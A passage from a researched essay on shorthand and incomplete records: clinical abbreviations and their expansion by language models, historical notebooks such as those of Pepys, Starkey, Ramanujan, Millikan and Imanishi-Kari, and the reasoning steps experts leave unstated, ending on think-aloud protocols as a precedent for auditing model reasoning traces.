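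The trial was small, and the researchers chose the ten terms to vary in difficulty, so the average of 62 per cent is a poor guide to notes in general. The differences between terms are more useful, because they suggest that a hospital could gain a lot by expanding a few dozen common abbreviations whose full forms are everyday words.

### Banning the worst abbreviations

In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued a "Do Not Use" list of abbreviations. It bans "U" for "units" because a reader can mistake a handwritten U for a zero or a 4 and give many times the intended dose of insulin. It also bans "IU" (international units), "QD" (daily) and "QOD" (every other day), along with "MS", "MSO4" and "MgSO4", because readers can confuse morphine sulfate with magnesium sulfate. Doctors must also write "5 mg" instead of "5.0 mg", which can be misread as 50 mg, and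 "0.5 mg" instead of ".5 mg", which can be misread as 5 mg.

The list is short and covers medication orders and similar documents, so it would still allow a line like "r/o PE". Even so, in its early years it was among the safety goals hospitals failed most often. Abushaiqa and colleagues (2007) reported that one American hospital cut the share of medication orders with unsafe abbreviations from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent by persistently educating and reminding its staff.

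Software can also intervene as the doctor types. Myers and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 59 doctors to three versions of a program for writing notes. One made them correct forbidden abbreviations themselves, another made the corrections for them, and the third did nothing. In handwritten notes, which the program could not correct, all three groups used fewer forbidden abbreviations over time, but the doctors who had to make the corrections themselves improved the most. Their knowledge of which abbreviations the hospital forbade did not improve, so the program seems to have changed their habits without teaching them the rules.

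That trial seems to conflict with the claim by Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, that alerts have not been shown to change doctors' behaviour. Their further claim that doctors dislike alerts is better supported. Doctors may gain little from abbreviating, however. *Bridging Communication Gaps to Enhance Patient Safety* describes the time saved by writing "PT" for "physiotherapy" as marginal and attributes the habit to heavy documentation demands and local convention.

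Swedish and Finnish law sets a general standard instead of a list, requiring notes to contain only well-known, accepted abbreviations, according to *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts*. But every abbreviation in Sheppard's audit was well known to somebody, and a doctor who uses one every day can't easily judge who else knows it.

### Inventories of meanings

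The alternative to changing what doctors write is to decode it afterwards. This requires a sense inventory, a list of abbreviations with all their known meanings. In 2021, Grossman Liu and others merged eight existing inventories into one with 104,057 abbreviations and 170,426 meanings.

A larger inventory of abbreviations is more likely to include the right meaning, but it also contains more wrong ones. *No BLT* (2026) takes its title from a surgeon's instruction to avoid bending, lifting or twisting, and lists "bilateral lung transplantation", "blood test" and "bright light test" among the other meanings of BLT. "FOB" can mean the foot of the bed, the father of the baby, an examination of the airways or hidden blood in the stool. A doctor would usually know at once which was meant, but a patient using the list might not.

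Deciphering local abbreviations requires local annotation. For *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, eleven medical graduates spent three months marking and expanding the abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries, or about eight a week each. Nearly all the summaries came from cardiology.

### A program that outscored doctors

Programs that learn to expand abbreviations need examples of the same text in short and full versions, but hospitals have few such notes. In *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (2022), Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues at Google made their own examples by shortening ordinary health pages from the web, using a dictionary of 5,794 pairs of abbreviations and meanings. "Patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". They then trained a language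 model to turn the short version back into the original, without needing any patient records.

They compared the model with people on 30 short passages that clinicians had written for the study. Each group had three members.

| | Abbreviations they tried to expand | Attempts that were right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 35% | 83% | 29% |
| Laypeople with Google | 83% | 90% | 75% |
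| Medical students | 91% | 97% | 89% |
| Physicians | 92% | 96% | 89% |
| The model | 98% | 99% | 98% |

The laypeople were engineers who worked in health, so the general public would probably do worse. Most of them failed by leaving abbreviations unexpanded, which is safer than expanding them wrongly. The model's lead over the physicians also comes mostly from the first column. Everyone was told to skip abbreviations they were unsure of, the physicians could not look anything up, and some didn't bother to expand abbreviations like "cm". When physicians did expand an abbreviation, they were right almost as often as the model.

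The model did a little worse on text from real hospitals, with overall scores from 92 to 97 per cent. Those are high figures for a single abbreviation, but a note contains many. The neurology notes that Hier and colleagues studied had about 16 each. If an expander gets 97 per cent right and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that it makes none in such a note is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61,

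so about four notes in ten would contain at least one wrong expansion.

### How an expander picks a meaning

An expander has two kinds of evidence, how common each meaning is and how well it fits the surrounding words. In the simplest version it multiplies them:

P(meaning | context) ∝ P(meaning) × P(context | meaning).

In an imaginary neurology clinic, "MS" means multiple sclerosis 80 per cent of the time, mental status 15 per cent and morphine sulfate 5 per cent. "Altered" comes before "MS" in one in five of the notes where "MS" means mental status, but in only one in a thousand of the others. "Stable" follows "MS" equally often whether it means multiple sclerosis or mental status, and never when it means morphine sulfate.

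| Meaning of "MS" | Before reading the context | In "altered MS" | In "MS stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 80% | 3% | 84% |
| Mental status | 15% | 97% | 16% |
| Morphine sulfate | 5% | under 1% | 0% |

The context outweighs the clinic's habits in the first phrase. In the second, it does not distinguish between the two likely meanings, so the expander chooses the more common one.

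Rajkomar's model is a neural network that produces the whole expanded sentence at once instead of keeping a table like this, so each abbreviation can help it interpret the others. One of the team's examples uses "pt" three times, and the model correctly wrote "patient", "physical therapy" and "prothrombin time", a measure of how fast blood clots. Reading "lbp" as "low back pain" made physical therapy likely, and bruising suggested a clotting test.

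When the expander prints its choice, the note becomes easier to read, but any mistake is harder to find. In the imaginary clinic, "MS stable" always becomes "multiple sclerosis stable", which is wrong 16 per cent of the time because the doctor was describing the patient's mental state. A reader of the original note could see the abbreviation and wonder what it stood for, but a reader of the expanded note sees an ordinary English phrase, with no sign that the doctor might have meant something else.

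Coined terms make this worse. When Rajkomar's model expanded an abbreviation, it always used a meaning from the dictionary used in its training. If a ward gives a familiar abbreviation its own meaning, such a system can leave it unexpanded or replace it with a meaning the writer didn't intend. The researchers also had to push the model to expand more. Once it made no further changes, they took its second-choice output whenever the score was above a threshold, and repeated the process. The model then caught more abbreviations, with little sign of harm in the test passages, but those passages used terms from the dictionary.

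An error in expanding an abbreviation can also affect every later step. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* (2026) describes a system that expands abbreviations, translates the German notes into English, links them to standard medical concepts and finally decides, without going back to the doctor's original text, whether the patient has heart failure.

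### General-purpose language models

General-purpose language models can now expand clinical abbreviations on request, so hospitals no longer need a system trained specially for the task. How well the models interpret an abbreviation depends partly on how often its meaning is explained on the web. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested this with 100 questions about shorthand from one American hospital's discharge notes. They gave the models very little context, because in an older test set the full term sometimes appeared a few words before its abbreviation.

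How often a term appeared in the hospital's notes was almost unrelated to how often it appeared online. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurred 10,766 times in the notes, but the researchers estimated that only 12 documents in a very large collection of web text used it in that sense. Every model they tested on it failed except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 96 per cent on the whole set. The best open model scored 84 per cent, after extra training on notes from the same source. Those models are now old, and newer ones probably know "AVSS", but they can't learn a term from web text if it has never been used outside the ward.

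Hier and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite 1,618 neurology notes, expanding abbreviations, correcting spelling and sorting the contents under standard headings. A detailed comparison of 20 rewritten notes with their originals found no loss of clinical content. That is a small sample for finding rare errors. If one note in ten had lost something, a sample of 20 would still have about a 12 per cent chance of containing only intact notes.

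Their instructions show how easily a prompt can bias the result. They gave "MS" as an example of a term to resolve from context, and supplied "multiple sclerosis" as the answer. Most of the patients had multiple sclerosis, so this would usually be right, but it makes the mistake in "MS stable" more likely. They also told GPT-4 to keep the original abbreviation in brackets for common terms. An auditor would rather keep the rare abbreviations, because a model is most likely to expand those wrongly. *ACE-ICD* (2025) has a model drop every acronym once it has expanded it. That is reasonable for its purpose of creating extra training text for medical coding software, but an auditor could not check the expanded text without the original.

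GPT-4 also replaced "feeling blue" with "symptoms of depression". This turns what sounds like the patient's words into what sounds like a doctor's conclusion, rather than expanding shorthand. As Hier and colleagues acknowledge, a language model can't resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear, and it can't verify that the care described in a note took place.

An expansion is easier to check when the output has to fit a fixed system. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on linking terms in discharge summaries to numerical codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. When the models worked from memory, 11 to 19 per cent of their codes did not exist. They invented the most codes for short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. The researchers work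 for a company that sells a competing product, which they used to help label the test data. They admit that this favours the product in their accuracy comparison, but their count of invented codes doesn't depend on those labels.

Most of the invented codes broke the catalogue's rules. The last digit of a real code is a check digit calculated from the others, so a simple program can reject a false one. When the models had to choose from codes retrieved by a search, they invented almost none but missed more of the terms they should have coded. English phrases have no check digit, so a program cannot reject "multiple sclerosis stable" in the same way when the doctor meant something else.

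Patients need terms like "myocardial infarction" translated, and language models can do that too. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (2026), readers answered 62 per cent of questions correctly after reading original medical reports and 82 per cent after reading versions simplified by ChatGPT. Scores improved least for pathology reports, from 51 to 61 per cent, and that difference could be due to chance. A simplified report departs further from the original than an expanded one does, so an auditor has even more reason to keep the original alongside it.

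### Whether notes changed when patients could read them

Since April 2021, federal rules have required American health providers to give patients free access to their electronic records. If doctors wrote their notes for whoever would read them, the notes should have become plainer.

Some doctors say they write their notes differently when patients can read them. Delbanco and colleagues (2012) followed 105 primary care doctors in three parts of the United States who let their patients read visit notes for a year. Between 3 and 36 per cent of the doctors, depending on the site and the question, reported changing the content of their notes, and up to 21 per cent said they spent more time writing. At the end of the year, no doctor chose to stop sharing notes, and 99 per cent of the patients who answered the survey wanted the sharing to continue.

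The notes themselves changed less. Rahimian and colleagues (2021) compared 143,888 notes written by 60 cancer and blood specialists in Boston before and after their hospital opened notes to patients. Progress notes became about 8 per cent longer, and the schooling a reader would need fell from 11.50 to 11.33 years. First-visit notes and letters between doctors did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, and clinical notes were getting longer anyway. Holmgren and Apathy (2022) studied the 2021 national rule and found no meaningful change in the length of notes or the time clinicians spent on them.

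Neither length nor readability shows whether doctors used fewer abbreviations. Replacing "HTN" with "hypertension" can worsen a note's readability score while making it much clearer to a patient. Notes might get longer because doctors spell terms out or because they copy in more test results. *Bridging Communication Gaps* reports that abbreviations are still frequent in discharge summaries, which patients are supposed to use to care for themselves at home.

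A likely reason is that patients, unlike the partners in the tangram experiments, read without replying. Doctors hear from colleagues who need a note by the end of the shift, but they don't see patients trying to work out what "HF" means.

Some of the changes doctors report may make their notes less useful to an auditor. In Delbanco's study, doctors reported changing how they wrote about mental illness, obesity and drug or alcohol abuse. A gentler phrase can be just as accurate and less insulting, but a doctor who expects the patient to read the note may also leave out a suspicion. So if mentions of heavy drinking fall after a hospital opens its notes to patients, an auditor can't conclude that the patients are drinking less.

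## Private notes and laboratory notebooks

Someone who writes "ask J re Tuesday" on an envelope expects to be the note's only reader, probably within a few hours. Notes like this are the extreme case of shorthand, in which the writer and the reader are the same person at different times, so a single word is enough if it reminds them of the rest.

The notation used for overhearers also covers forgetting. If C is what the writer knew on the day, and C′ the part of it they still remember later, the later reader lacks

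H(M|C′) − H(M|C) = I(M;C|C′),

which is zero on the day of writing and grows with forgetting. Writers are badly placed to allow for this, because they have to judge what will be obvious next year by what is obvious now. Nor do they have the doubts that led people to keep their tangram descriptions long for an absent reader.

### Inner speech

In *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1934) used examples from conversation to explain why language addressed to oneself can be so short. When people waiting for a tram see it approach, one of them may say only "Coming", because the others already know the subject. Vygotsky called such speech predicative because the speaker keeps the predicate and drops the subject and the words attached to it. He also cited Levin and Kitty in *Anna Karenina*, who understand each other well enough to propose and accept by writing only the first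 letter of each word.

Speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence only when they have the same thing in mind. People already know what they are thinking about in inner speech, the silent speech in which they think, so Vygotsky expected it to be predicative as a rule, with the subject left out. He also thought that a word in inner speech takes on associations from the whole situation, so that expressing it to someone else might take many sentences. Such a word is close to a coined term that only one person uses.

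Vygotsky put written language at the opposite extreme from inner speech, because the reader is absent and the writer has to spell everything out. A private note is written down but, like inner speech, is addressed to the writer, so one might expect it to be nearly as brief. This extends Vygotsky's theory, which was about thought rather than notes.

Nobody can record inner speech directly, so Vygotsky relied on young children, who often talk aloud to themselves while they play. He held that this talk becomes more abbreviated between the ages of three and seven, until a child doing a puzzle says "Fits" instead of "This piece fits". Later researchers have questioned how regularly that happens. Evidence from adults offers some support. They leave out more, and refer more often to things they don't specify, when they think aloud while solving a problem than when they report on their own thinking.

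Inner speech can be condensed, but people may expand it or start talking aloud when they find a task hard or stressful. If notes follow the same pattern, a notebook will be most detailed where its writer was struggling and least detailed where the work was routine. An auditor would then be wrong to treat a bare page as a sign of skimped work.

### Descriptions written for oneself

In 1968 Robert Krauss, P. S. Vivekananthan and Sidney Weinheimer asked people to name colours. Some chose names that would help them pick out the colours themselves later, and others chose names for another person to use. The participants then tried to match names to colours. They did best with names they had chosen themselves, less well with names that other people had chosen for someone else, and worst with names that other people had chosen for their own use.

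Susan Fussell and Krauss found the same order in 1989 with abstract figures. Students wrote longer and more literal descriptions for another student than for themselves. Their descriptions for themselves drew more on what the figure reminded them of. For a figure shaped like a lampshade, a student might write "Gran's hall" for themselves and "a cone with the top cut off" for another student.

The design separates the effect of the intended reader from the effect of the writer's own knowledge, which an auditor usually meets together. Strangers read both private descriptions and descriptions written for others, so the difference in how well they did with each must come from whom the writer had in mind. When the writer and a stranger both read private descriptions, the difference comes from what the writer knows. Strangers did better with descriptions written for others, but not as well as people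 reading their own words. The extra length of those descriptions seems to depend on having another reader at all, since people write no more for several readers than for one.

Both the strangers and the writers had an easier task than they would in practice. The strangers could see the colours or figures they had to choose from, and the writers were not rereading their notes after ten years.

### Pepys's diary and its key

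Samuel Pepys, a naval administrator in London, kept a diary of about 1.25 million words from 1660 to 1669. He wrote most of it in tachygraphy, a stenography system that Thomas Shelton had published in the 1620s. Stenography isn't normally shorthand in the sense used here, but the literary scholar Kate Loveman (2025) shows in *Shorthand and Secrecy* that Pepys's diary partly fits that sense.

Shelton's system has a symbol for each letter and for many common words. Writers show a vowel inside a word by where they place the next symbol, so a "t" directly above a "c" makes "cat" and one directly below makes "cut". Shelton also told them to drop any letter a reader could easily deduce, so "slop" may mean "slop", "slope" or "sloop", and readers can tell which only from the context. Pepys added his own abbreviations, such as "la" for "last".

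John Smith, who first transcribed Pepys's diary, almost certainly had a key to its shorthand. Loveman examined his transcript and concluded that he had identified the system very early and got hold of a manual, as she explains in History Today's *The Hidden Diary of Samuel Pepys*. One clue is that Smith knew some of the arbitrary symbols for whole words, which are hard to work out from the page. He kept quiet about the manual and called himself the diary's "decipherer". The usual story, which would make a good warning to auditors if it were true, is that he worked without a key. A review in the London Review of Books summarizes the version in Claire Tomalin's 2002 biography, in which Magdalene College, Cambridge, which owned the diary, hired Smith as an undergraduate. He worked on it for three years for £200, unaware that Shelton's manual was in the same library.

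Pepys's diary is therefore better evidence of how much work remains after a reader has the key. A literal transcription of the entry for the first day of the Great Fire begins "Sum of our mades siting up lat la nit". Editors have to turn that into English and supply nearly all the punctuation. Where Pepys wrote "fallod", one edition has "fallowed" and another "followed". Such choices can make him seem either modern or quaint.

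The manual was less help with the passages Pepys most wanted to hide, which were mostly about sex, some of it forced on women. From 1664 he wrote some of these passages in French, and later in a mixture of languages. From 1667 he inserted dummy letters, so that "Deb" became "Deleb". Mynors Bright, who produced a new transcription in the 1870s, at first mistook the French for a different cipher. He nearly gave up on the dummy letters before he tried removing every other letter, and even that didn't always work.

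Printed editions also leave out information that is visible in the manuscript. Pepys wrote certain words in ordinary longhand, and Loveman thinks he used some of them to help him find passages again. After his wife caught him with her young companion Deb Willet in October 1668, he disguised what he had been doing in the diary but wrote Willet's name in longhand. The standard modern edition does not mark which words were in longhand.

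The first published edition of Pepys's diary, edited by Lord Braybrooke in 1825, included about a quarter of the text and omitted all of Pepys's sexual encounters. The critic Francis Jeffrey noticed that Pepys seemed suspiciously fond of a maid, Mary Mercer, and guessed that he had not told his diary the whole truth. In fact, Pepys had recorded the encounters. A later edition kept a scene in which Pepys's wife came to his bedside with red-hot tongs, but omitted the affair that explained it. An auditor who finds a gap in a copied record needs to check the original before concluding that the writer left something out.

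### Starkey's recipes and the laboratory

An alchemist's recipe is harder to decode, because there may be no key. Alchemists disguised their ingredients with cover names. Some names kept the same meaning for centuries, but others changed meaning from author to author, so a list compiled from one writer's work may mislead someone reading another's.

George Starkey, an American who moved to London in 1650, published alchemical works as Eirenaeus Philalethes. These works are full of fiery dragons, rabid dogs and "Diana's doves", but his private notebooks are much clearer. *Newton's commentary on Starkey's Introitus Apertus* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes a passage describing the notebooks as models of scholarly clarity. Starkey wanted to keep his methods from other alchemists, but he needed notes he could use to repeat his own experiments.

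The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe published an edition of Starkey's notebooks and correspondence. The notebooks show the working methods behind his books. Newman and Principe also tested their interpretations in the laboratory. According to Discover, they went through notebooks full of odd symbols and coded language, then made replicas of the glassware that early alchemists had used.

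The test works because each interpretation of a cover name predicts what the recipe will produce. If a name stands for antimony, then following the recipe with antimony should give the colours, crystals or smells that the alchemist recorded. One of Starkey's recipes was for "sophick mercury", a specially prepared mercury that he believed could help make the philosophers' stone. According to National Geographic (2016), modern scholars interpret the recipe as repeatedly distilling mercury and then heating it with gold. The product grows delicate branches. Starkey, who thought the metal had come alive, also noted a tree-like growth.

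A metal tree is fairly strong evidence for an interpretation, since most wrong guesses wouldn't produce one. A dull grey powder is much weaker evidence, because many mixtures would yield it. Even a striking result supports only the interpretations of names that affected it. If two substances work equally well in the same step, the experiment can't show which one the alchemist used.

A failed experiment is also hard to interpret. Principe once tried to make a golden glass of antimony from a recipe under the name of Basil Valentine, another alchemical author, and kept getting dirty lumps. He succeeded when he used ore from eastern Europe, which contained a little quartz. The recipe doesn't mention quartz, and its author presumably didn't know that it mattered. (Much of what experts know is never written down.) If Principe had stopped earlier, he might have concluded that he had misread the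 text or that its author was dishonest.

Isaac Newton studied Starkey's work closely, but his notes show that knowing what one writer meant by a term may not tell a reader what another meant by it. Starkey used "Green Lion" for antimony and its ores. Newton learned the term from him, but Newman discovered from the notebooks that Newton used it for something else. Ball (2015) reports that Newman hoped to identify what Newton meant by repeating his experiments. Indiana University, which has recreated some of the products of Newton's recipes, describes the recipes as sometimes "telegraphic". Researchers have to fill in procedures that he probably knew too well to write down.

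Newton also copied out other people's work, so a manuscript in his handwriting isn't necessarily his own. Scholars once took one such manuscript, *Clavis* (Latin for "key"), as his account of an experiment. Newman showed in 1987 that the text came from a letter from Starkey to the chemist Robert Boyle.

### Ramanujan's unproved entries

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled three notebooks with results, mostly between 1903 and 1914, when he left for England. He gave very few proofs. *Ramanujan's Notebooks* (Berndt, 1985) suggests several reasons. Ramanujan meant the notebooks for his own use and no doubt felt that he could reconstruct a proof if he needed one. Paper was expensive, so he did most of his working on a slate. He had also learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed about 6,000 theorems with hardly any proofs, and he naturally recorded his own in the same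 way.

The English mathematicians G. N. Watson and B. M. Wilson began editing Ramanujan's notebooks in 1929 and expected to take five years. Wilson died in 1935, Watson's interest faded, and they never finished. Bruce Berndt, an American number theorist, began in May 1977 with a single chapter of 87 results, which took him about a year. He then obtained Watson and Wilson's notes and started again near the beginning. Berndt told Rao in *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt* that he could not have completed several of the later chapters without Watson's work. Many colleagues and former students also helped.

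*Fifty Golden Years with Ramanujan* (Dixit, 2024) reports that Berndt counted 3,254 results in Ramanujan's notebooks. For each one, Berndt either gave a proof or cited a published one. The work filled five volumes and, according to the University of Illinois' *Bruce C Berndt*, took more than twenty years, or about three results a week. He warned Rao that the count wasn't official, since someone else might count five examples of a theorem as five results where he had counted one.

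Berndt found many small slips but only five or ten serious mistakes. *Percentage of Ramanujan's conjectures that were proven correct* (2018) works this out as more than 99.7 per cent correct. (It quotes Berndt as giving the total as 3,542, probably because someone mixed up the order of the digits, but the percentage is about the same either way.)

Before Berndt could prove an entry, he had to decide what it meant. Ramanujan often left his notation unexplained and rarely stated the conditions under which a formula held. He wrote Σ 1/x, for example, for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/x. That is clear enough if x is a whole number, but Ramanujan also used it for other values of x, and Berndt found that he meant different things by it in different places:

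| What Σ 1/x may mean | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1/n for each whole number n up to x | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| ψ(x + 1) + γ, a smooth curve that passes through those sums | 1.500 | 1.680 |
| log x + γ, which comes close to the sums when x is large | 1.270 | 1.494 |

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and ψ is the digamma function. A formula that is true on one of these readings can be false on another, and several of Ramanujan's theorems look wrong until the reader picks the right reading.

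This makes the low error rate a little less impressive than it seems. If an editor tries different readings until a formula comes out true, its truth is no longer independent evidence that the writer was accurate. But an editor can't make every formula true this way, because Σ 1/x had only a few plausible readings and an intricate identity is very unlikely to hold by accident under one of them. In a few cases Berndt could not work out what Ramanujan had intended and said so.

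A proof also doesn't show how Ramanujan found the result. Berndt wrote that for most of the work "we have no idea how Ramanujan made his discoveries". Where Ramanujan did sketch an argument, it could be wrong even though the theorem was right. His argument for a deep formula about power series, for instance, isn't valid for any of the examples he gave with it. An auditor could rely on Berndt's proofs to establish that the results are sound, but would still lack most of the record needed to establish what Ramanujan did and in what order.

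### Millikan's private remarks

The physicist Robert Millikan left a different kind of notebook, with plenty of numbers and a few frank comments. He was measuring the charge of the electron by watching tiny charged drops of oil between two metal plates. A drop falls at a steady speed v₁ when the plates are off, and rises at a steady speed v₂ when an electric field E pulls it upward. Air resistance is proportional to speed, so for a drop of weight w and charge q,

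w = kv₁ and qE − w = kv₂,

where k is the same in both equations. Eliminating k gives

q = (w/E) × (v₁ + v₂)/v₁.

If charge comes in units of a single size e, every charge q should be a whole-number multiple of e. Felix Ehrenhaft, a physicist in Vienna, disputed this and reported charges smaller than an electron's.

In 1913 Millikan published results for 58 drops and stated that this was "not a selected group of drops" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. The historian Gerald Holton went through Millikan's notebooks for a study published in 1978 and found many more drops. Millikan had written comments such as "Publish this surely, beautiful!" beside some measurements and "Error high will not use" beside others.

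Holton concluded that Millikan had selected his data, and that Millikan's belief in a single unit of charge had helped him decide which drops to trust. Ehrenhaft did not share that belief and accepted odd readings as valid. Holton saw Millikan's selection as the kind of judgement a good experimenter needs, not as fraud, but other writers soon put Millikan on lists of scientists who had cheated.

In a 1981 paper, Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, tested the effect of the selection by using the recorded times and voltages to calculate charges for drops that Millikan had left out. Millikan recorded 107 drops in the roughly 60 days between the first and last ones he published, and he omitted 49 of them. Including the good measurements among those 49 would have changed his value for e very little. The selection mainly made the results look somewhat more precise than they were.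 Millikan had never calculated a charge for many of the omitted drops, so he can't have rejected those because the answer was inconvenient.

Franklin's recalculation therefore settled whether the omissions had produced Millikan's result, but not whether Millikan's statement about the drops was true. Taken literally, the statement was false. The physicist David Goodstein later defended it, arguing that in context Millikan meant only the drops with complete enough measurements.

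Millikan's value for e was about 0.6 per cent too low, mostly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The enthusiastic remarks, which attracted most of the suspicion, did not contribute to this error. He used the same figure for all the drops, including those he didn't like, so an auditor looking only for signs of selection would have missed the largest error.

### The Imanishi-Kari notebooks

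In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, an immunologist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a paper in the journal *Cell* with David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, and others. It reported that inserting a gene into mice had changed the antibodies they made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, came across 17 pages of laboratory records that seemed to contradict the paper. Her challenge led to years of investigations by universities, the National Institutes of Health and a committee of Congress.

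Imanishi-Kari kept poor records. She left data on loose sheets and assembled some of them into a notebook long after the experiments, with dates that weren't always reliable. Investigators suspected that she had invented some of the data to answer her critics. The congressional committee asked the US Secret Service, which has experts in forged documents, to examine the pages.

The examiners looked at inks, paper and the impressions that writing on one sheet leaves on the sheet beneath. They also studied printed tapes from radiation counters, which Imanishi-Kari had stuck onto her pages. To find when each tape had been printed, they compared its paper, ink and typeface with those of dated tapes that other scientists had kept from the same kinds of machine. They reported that some of her tapes matched ones printed well before the dates on her pages, which suggested that she had attached old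 tapes to experiments that never took place.

In 1994 the federal Office of Research Integrity found her guilty on 19 charges of misconduct and proposed to bar her from federal research money for ten years. In June 1996, after hearing witnesses for several weeks, an appeals panel of the Department of Health and Human Services rejected all 19 charges and cancelled the ban.

The panel did not find the forensic evidence convincing enough to prove fabrication. A match between two tapes shows that they could have come from the same printer, ribbon and roll of paper. The match dates a tape only if the laboratory used its supplies in order and the examiners compared enough tapes from other periods to rule out an equally good match. The page has to be dated separately from the tape. If someone copied last year's results onto a clean sheet, the record is late but may still be accurate.

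The investigators also made a statistical argument based on the final digits of Imanishi-Kari's handwritten counts. A machine's counts should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, but people who make up numbers tend to favour certain digits. Her final digits were unevenly distributed. Rounding by hand can also produce an uneven pattern, so the argument depends on knowing how she copied the numbers down.

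The panel didn't vindicate her record-keeping or the paper, which it described as "rife with errors". It also noted that some of the supposedly fabricated data did not appear in the paper, and some did little to support it. That is hard to explain if she had invented the data to defend the paper.

A rough calculation shows why disorder counts for so little as evidence of deceit. Suppose that 2 per cent of researchers under investigation have invented data, and that 70 per cent of those have disorderly notebooks, compared with 60 per cent of the honest ones. After finding a disorderly notebook, an investigator should put the chance of invention at

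0.02 × 0.70 / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 per cent. The figures are made up, but the result will be similar whenever honest people are nearly as untidy as dishonest ones. Terse notes are weak evidence for the same reason, since people who write for themselves leave things out whether or not they have something to hide. Disorder might even count slightly in a researcher's favour, because someone who invents a record for inspectors can take care to make it look neat.

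The result is very different for evidence that honest researchers seldom produce. Suppose a counting machine's automatic log shows no run on the day the researcher claims to have used it. If that happens with 1 per cent of honest researchers and 50 per cent of those who invent data, the same 2 per cent probability of fabrication rises to about 50 per cent. Even then, the investigator would have to ask whether the researcher had written down the wrong day, which would be a common mistake in a notebook assembled months later. Rules that require scientists to date and sign each page as they go are partly meant to remove that excuse.

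## The steps experts leave out

A signed and dated notebook page can still lack the reasoning that connects its entries. Experts leave out steps they expect a reader to supply, but they also leave out steps they no longer notice taking, so even an expert who tries to write everything down will produce an incomplete account.

### How several steps become one concept

Medical students learn how diseases work before they see many patients, and at first they reason through the biology. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, describe a study in which people at five levels of training explained a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Fourth-year students tried to account for almost every detail. Internists picked out only a few, and never mentioned bacteria or inflammation, though both are essential to the disease. They used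 broader terms that cover those steps, roughly as follows:

| What a student might spell out | What an internist says |
|---|---|
| Bacteria get into the bloodstream, and the body reacts with fever and inflammation | Sepsis |
| Bacteria settle on the aortic valve and damage it, so blood leaks back into the heart | Aortic insufficiency |
| Infected clumps break off the valve and block arteries elsewhere | Embolisms |

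A doctor who has applied the same chain of causes to many patients comes to use one concept in place of the chain. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulation. It can begin after a student has seen a few similar patients on a cardiology ward. An auditor can look up "sepsis" in a medical dictionary, but the definition won't explain what made the doctor think of it for a particular patient.

Experienced doctors might also leave out the biology because they have forgotten it, or because they still know it but no longer use it. Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, tested these possibilities against encapsulation. An earlier conference report, *On The Application of Medical Basic-Science Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Boshuizen, Schmidt and Coughlin, 1988), gives the details. Six novices, nine more advanced students and five experts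 read about a 38-year-old man with a history of heavy drinking and severe pain in the upper abdomen. He had chronic pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The participants thought aloud as they read the facts one card at a time (48 cards according to the conference report, 20 according to the later review), then explained the biology behind the case.

The experts gave the most detailed explanations of any group, which suggests that they had not forgotten the biology. They also seem to have used it when diagnosing, since the concepts in their explanations overlapped more with those they had used while thinking aloud. This overlap rose from 14.9 per cent among the novices to 56.2 per cent among the experts. The researchers concluded that the experts' clinical concepts incorporated the biology.

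The overlap doesn't show that the experts silently used the biology to reach the diagnosis. A doctor could recognize pancreatitis from the patient's drinking and an earlier attack, then use the same terms when asked to explain the diagnosis. *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Monajemi, 2014) describes both encapsulation and a rival "two-worlds" view, which holds that experts diagnose without biomedical knowledge. The pancreatitis study can't establish which view is right because it included only five experts and one case.

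In another experiment, Schmidt and Boshuizen gave people either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes to recall what they knew about endocarditis, then 30 seconds to study a case. The longer recall period helped students remember more of the case but made no difference to internists. That suggests the internists weren't working through the biology, which is consistent with either view.

Auditors can't count on getting the missing steps by asking for an explanation. The experts in the pancreatitis study gave plenty of detail when asked, but the internists in the endocarditis study gave condensed answers even though they had also been asked to explain the biology. An auditor may have to ask about a particular link, such as how the bacteria reached the valve. Experts may also remember less of the case. *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993)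 found that students partway through their training recalled more of a case than either novices or experts, unless everyone had to read it quickly.

Experts tend to give more detail when the work is unfamiliar. In a 1986 study by Patel, Arocha and Groen, physicians gave more biological explanation for cases outside their own specialty. Within a specialty, those who did more research and saw fewer patients also explained more.

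### Thinking aloud

Psychologists have spent decades studying how much of a person's reasoning they can reconstruct from an incomplete record. Their main method is the think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. It is the closest human precedent for auditing a model's reasoning trace, because both texts are produced during the work and the reader has to infer the rest of the process. The parallel is imperfect because people go on thinking whether or not they speak, whereas a model's later steps can depend on what it has written. However, models can also solve some problems without writing out their steps.

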